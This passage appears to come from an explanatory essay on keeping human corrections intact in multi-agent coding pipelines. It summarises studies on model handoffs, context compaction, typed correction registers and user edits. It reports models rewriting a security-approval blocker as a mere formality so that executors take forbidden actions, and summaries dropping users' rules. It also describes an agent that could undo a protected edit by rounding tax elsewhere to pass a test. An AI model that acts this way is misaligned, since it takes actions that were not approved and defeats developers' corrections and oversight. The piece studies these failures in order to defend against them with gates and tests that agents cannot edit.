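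To keep the developer's result, someone also has to change the test's expected result to £1.19 and change any instruction to round each item. The file alone doesn't show whether this is right. The developer may have changed the rounding only to reproduce a customer's complaint, and expected the agents to restore it. The water level in the tank was just as ambiguous when the operator flushed a pipe.

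The orchestrator also needs the correction. If only the coding agent receives it, the orchestrator may see an unfinished task called "round tax on each item" and assign it to a new agent. For the same reason, the lower controller in a cascade reports the value in force to the controller above it.

### How much of another model's work to inherit

Instead of editing the context, a developer could discard it and start a fresh agent on the existing files. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of doing this when one model takes over from another. The study used 500 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check whether a repair works. It paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol), and one took over from the other partway through a repair.

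The new model always received the edited files and the original task. The researchers varied what else it received, and the table shows the share of faults repaired and the average cost per task.

| Besides the files and the task | Claude, cheaper to stronger | GPT, cheaper to stronger | Claude, stronger to cheaper | GPT, stronger to cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
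| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Nothing | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| No switch, cheaper model throughout | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| No switch, stronger model throughout | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

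When the stronger model took over with the full transcript, it recovered less than half of the quality gap between the two models. Removing the transcript improved the results in both model families. For Claude, each later step also cost more than twice as much with the transcript as with a summary by the outgoing model. Ganz and colleagues calculated from their single-model runs that discarding the cheaper model's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, and repaired 79.2% of the faults. Changing the model and continuing the same conversation, the obvious choice, was therefore the worst option for both quality and cost.

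The transcript helped when the stronger model handed over to the cheaper one. Without it, the cheaper model's repair rate was about 5 percentage points lower in both families. It also took more steps, probably because it had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

The timing of the switch mattered too. Ganz and colleagues set seven switch points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model usually took. With the full transcript, switching to a stronger Claude model recovered 57% of the quality gap at the three earliest points and 39% at the four latest. For a switch to a stronger GPT model, the share fell from 44% to 30%. When the switch was to a cheaper model, the share rose from 35% to 61% for Claude but slipped from 81% to 77% for GPT.

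Telling the new model that a different model had done the earlier work helped only a little. In a test with Claude, it raised the share of repaired faults from 69.3% to 70.5% when the stronger model took over. Telling the model about the transfer is evidently not enough to undo the effect of the inherited text.

Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per configuration, and their cost figures depend on current prices. They didn't test a person as the sender, so applying their results to a developer's edits is an extrapolation. Still, the results for the cheaper models suggest passing on the reasons along with the edited file when a developer's edit is better than what the agent would have done. Writing "the accountant requires a single rounding on the total" takes little time.

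Another reason not to conclude that a fresh start is harmless is that the new model in this experiment always received the complete task again, which was all it needed to know. A developer who has been correcting agents for three hours has usually added conditions that are written down only in those corrections, and a fresh start would lose them.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

Suppose the developer adds such a condition: nobody may publish the new checkout until the accountant has approved the tax calculation. The coding agent records the condition, the orchestrator puts it into a plan, and a third agent publishes the checkout, so the condition has to stay intact through two handoff records.

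Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether such conditions survive a handoff. In each of 1,296 episodes, a reviewing agent with access to all the facts correctly identified a blocker, an unmet requirement that forbids some action. A model then wrote a handoff record, and an executor chose an action based on it. In one example, someone wants to send a summary to an outside company, but the security review hasn't approved it. The model writes in the record that the approval is a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor mentions that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

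The researchers compared a record that stated the blocker in full with records written in ways that might weaken it. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the record presented it only as a caveat, postponed it, or left out what the next agent needed to act on it.

| How the model wrote the record | Episodes | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the blocker in full | 120 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
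| Left the approval to the next agent (ownership deferral) | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it over several stages (multihop compression) | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it in a form with fixed fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Compression damaged nearly every record but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral did. An executor may still be cautious when a record is vague, but the wording "check the approval if you think it necessary" gives it a reason to proceed.

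The results also depended on the model. The experiment used six model configurations, two of which were the same model with extended reasoning on and off. Across all conditions, the share of forbidden actions ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on.

Sun and colleagues then ran each of 64 damaged records through two executor set-ups, for 128 trials of each remedy. With the records unchanged, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of trials and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. The researchers restored four fields, which stated that the action must stop, which requirement was unmet, who could resolve it and what the agent could safely do instead. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell to 0.0%.

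The stop field mattered most. With the other three fields restored and the stop field left out, recognition was only 40.6% and the executor chose the forbidden action in 7.0% of trials. When any one of the other fields was left out instead, the executor never chose the forbidden action. In a related test with fresh records, adding only the stop field cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73.4%. For the shop, "do not publish" is therefore a much stronger note than "the accountant hasn't approved the tax calculation".

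Another remedy left the records as they were and told the executor to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, and to zero with stricter instructions. But even when the executor acts safely, the record stays damaged for whoever reads it next. A gate has the same limitation. It could refuse to publish without a recorded approval, regardless of what is in the handoff record, but the orchestrator might keep planning as if the checkout were already live.

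These percentages don't measure how often blockers disappear in working pipelines. The tests used synthetic tasks with a short list of possible actions, and kinds of handoff chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. The stages of the multihop compression took place within a single model response. The executor received the record, the goal and some visible notes, but not the full policy or the approval status, and its instructions were to treat the record as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. An agent that could look up the approval might have done better. The comparison between records is more reliable than the absolute rates, because only the record changed, not the underlying permissions.

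### What a summary drops

A correction can lose its effect even when one agent does all the work. When an agent's context is nearly full, the software usually has the model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines compaction in long programming tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they could not copy the program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after ten compactions. This part of the study covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing.

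The loss is easy to overlook because the work may not suffer. Among the models that compacted often enough to judge, the two with the largest contexts had task scores that barely changed when the researchers forced compaction earlier. The agents could recover most of what the summary had lost by rereading their own files, but they could not recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. In real sessions from the SWE-chat collection, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

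In the checkout example, the developer's edit would survive compaction because it is on disk, but summaries tend to lose instructions like the one not to change it back. After compaction, the agent would find a function that produces £1.19 and a test that expects £1.20, with no explanation for the difference.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a similar weakness. In natural coding sessions, no compaction method preserved more than 28.6% of users' side constraints. Users could improve a constraint's chances of being preserved by repeating it, stating it strictly or placing it near the end of the context. A more dependable remedy was to have a small language model read each user message and add any constraints to a list outside the conversation. This preserved many more of them, though an agent can still disregard a constraint on the list.

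### Corrections kept outside the conversation

In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of a register into three types of correction. They tested it on simulated robots, with a language model assigning the jobs. An operator makes a correction by filling in a form instead of writing a message.

| Type | Example | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | give Robot 2 no more jobs, because its battery is nearly empty | when the operator lifts it or the job it concerns is complete |
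| Priority | treat Job 6 as a cardiac arrest | when the job is complete or the operator cancels it |
| Strategy | keep the robots in separate areas | after a set number of planning cycles, or at the end of the mission |

Ordinary software rejects an incomplete form before it reaches the model. The software also starts every prompt with a list of all the corrections in force, with constraints first, then priorities, then strategies. The planning model can read the list but can't add to it or delete from it. The software writes the list afresh in each planning cycle, so a correction can't be lost in a summary.

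The expiry rules settle in advance whether the system should keep the person's result, which the edited file doesn't show. But a constraint can expire too soon. If the developer's rounding rule were attached to the job "rewrite the checkout", it would expire when that job was finished, and an agent working on the checkout a week later wouldn't receive it.

Tran and colleagues tested nine models in eight scenarios and ran each combination five times. In the late-interrupt scenario, a search task appears after the simulation has begun and a robot has to change course. The figures are the share of tasks completed.

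| Model | No correction | Typed correction |
|---|---|---|
| ASI1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-32B (each) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Six models improved, one stayed the same and two got much worse. The average across the nine fell from about 0.83 to 0.78. An operator who didn't know how a particular model would react would therefore have done slightly better, on average, by saying nothing.

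The corrections were more useful when they supplied a fact the model lacked. In one scenario, a high-priority task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach. Without the correction, four models completed nothing. With it, three of them rose to 0.75 and the fourth to 0.50. The other five models stayed at 0.75. But the results were mixed in a scenario where several robots had to work in formation. Two models rose from 0 to 1.00, one fell from 1.00 to 0, and two fell from 1.00 to 0.50.

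The experiment can't show that a typed correction works better than an ordinary message. The comparison group received no correction, and no group received the same information as free text, so any gain might come from the information alone. The operator's correction also arrived before the first planning cycle, even in the late-interrupt scenario, so the test didn't involve taking control from a planner that was already running. The results count completed tasks, which doesn't show whether a model was still following the correction ten cycles later. Several of the models are also well behind current ones.

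Tran and colleagues say that their fixed order of precedence resolves conflicts predictably. The program does sort the list predictably, but the assignments still depend on how the model uses the list, and no step in the published procedure checks them against the constraints. Such a check would be easy to add because the typed form puts "Robot 2" in its own field, so a gate could block any job for Robot 2 without interpreting a sentence. The constraint would then hold even with a model like ASI1, although the mission might still fail.

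### An override threshold for an edit

An operator who fills in a form has clearly issued a correction, but a developer may change a line in a file without leaving any such sign. Developers often make these edits. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions.

Tan and colleagues tested how agents cope with such edits. While an agent was repairing a fault, their software changed a few lines of the relevant code and sent the agent a message attributing the change to the user. The share of successful repairs fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models and 200 tasks. The drop was less than 2 points each for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and 16.5 points for Qwen3-Coder.

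These edits were wrong by design. SWE-Touch included an edit only if the tests still failed with it in place after the correct repair, so an agent could succeed only by removing or rewriting it. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent had kept the user's code. In the checkout example, the developer is right and the test is out of date, so an agent that did well in SWE-Touch might restore £1.20. The benchmark measures whether an agent notices a conflict and resolves it in favour of the original task, not whether it recognises that the person has changed the task.

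Unlike steering torque, an edit to a file has no strength to compare with a threshold. Size is a poor substitute, because a correction may change only one word, such as "item" to "total", while a code formatter can alter thousands of lines without changing what the code does. Other signals are better, but each can lead to missed and false overrides.

| Signal | Missed override | False override |
|---|---|---|
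| Number of changed lines | a one-word correction | automatic tidying of 300 files |
| Change during a pause | an edit while the agents are running | a scheduled update that happens to run during the pause |
| Change from the developer's account | an edit by a colleague with authority | an agent or program that uses the same account |
| A "keep this" mark | the developer forgets to set it | the developer forgets to remove it |

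The origin of a change is probably the best starting point, since software outside the model can check it. If the gate logs every write that an agent makes, any change missing from the log came from elsewhere. The gate can then hold the affected lines, so that agents can read them but not alter them, and ask the developer whether to keep the change or release it. The threshold for treating a change as an override should be low, because a false override leads only to an unnecessary question, while a missed one may lose the developer's work. A car whose lane-keeping yields gently and soon returns works in a similar way. If the tidying program touches 300 files, the software should ask once about all of them, because a developer who faces 300 questions will stop reading them.

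The "keep this" mark has to be a setting that agents can't change. If it were a comment in the code, an agent could copy it along with the surrounding lines or delete it while rewriting the function.

Holding the lines protects the text of the edit but not its effect. An agent still trying to make the test pass could leave the developer's function untouched and round each item's tax in another file before adding it up. The customer would then pay £1.20 again. To catch this, the developer needs a test that checks for £1.19 and that the agents can run but not edit.
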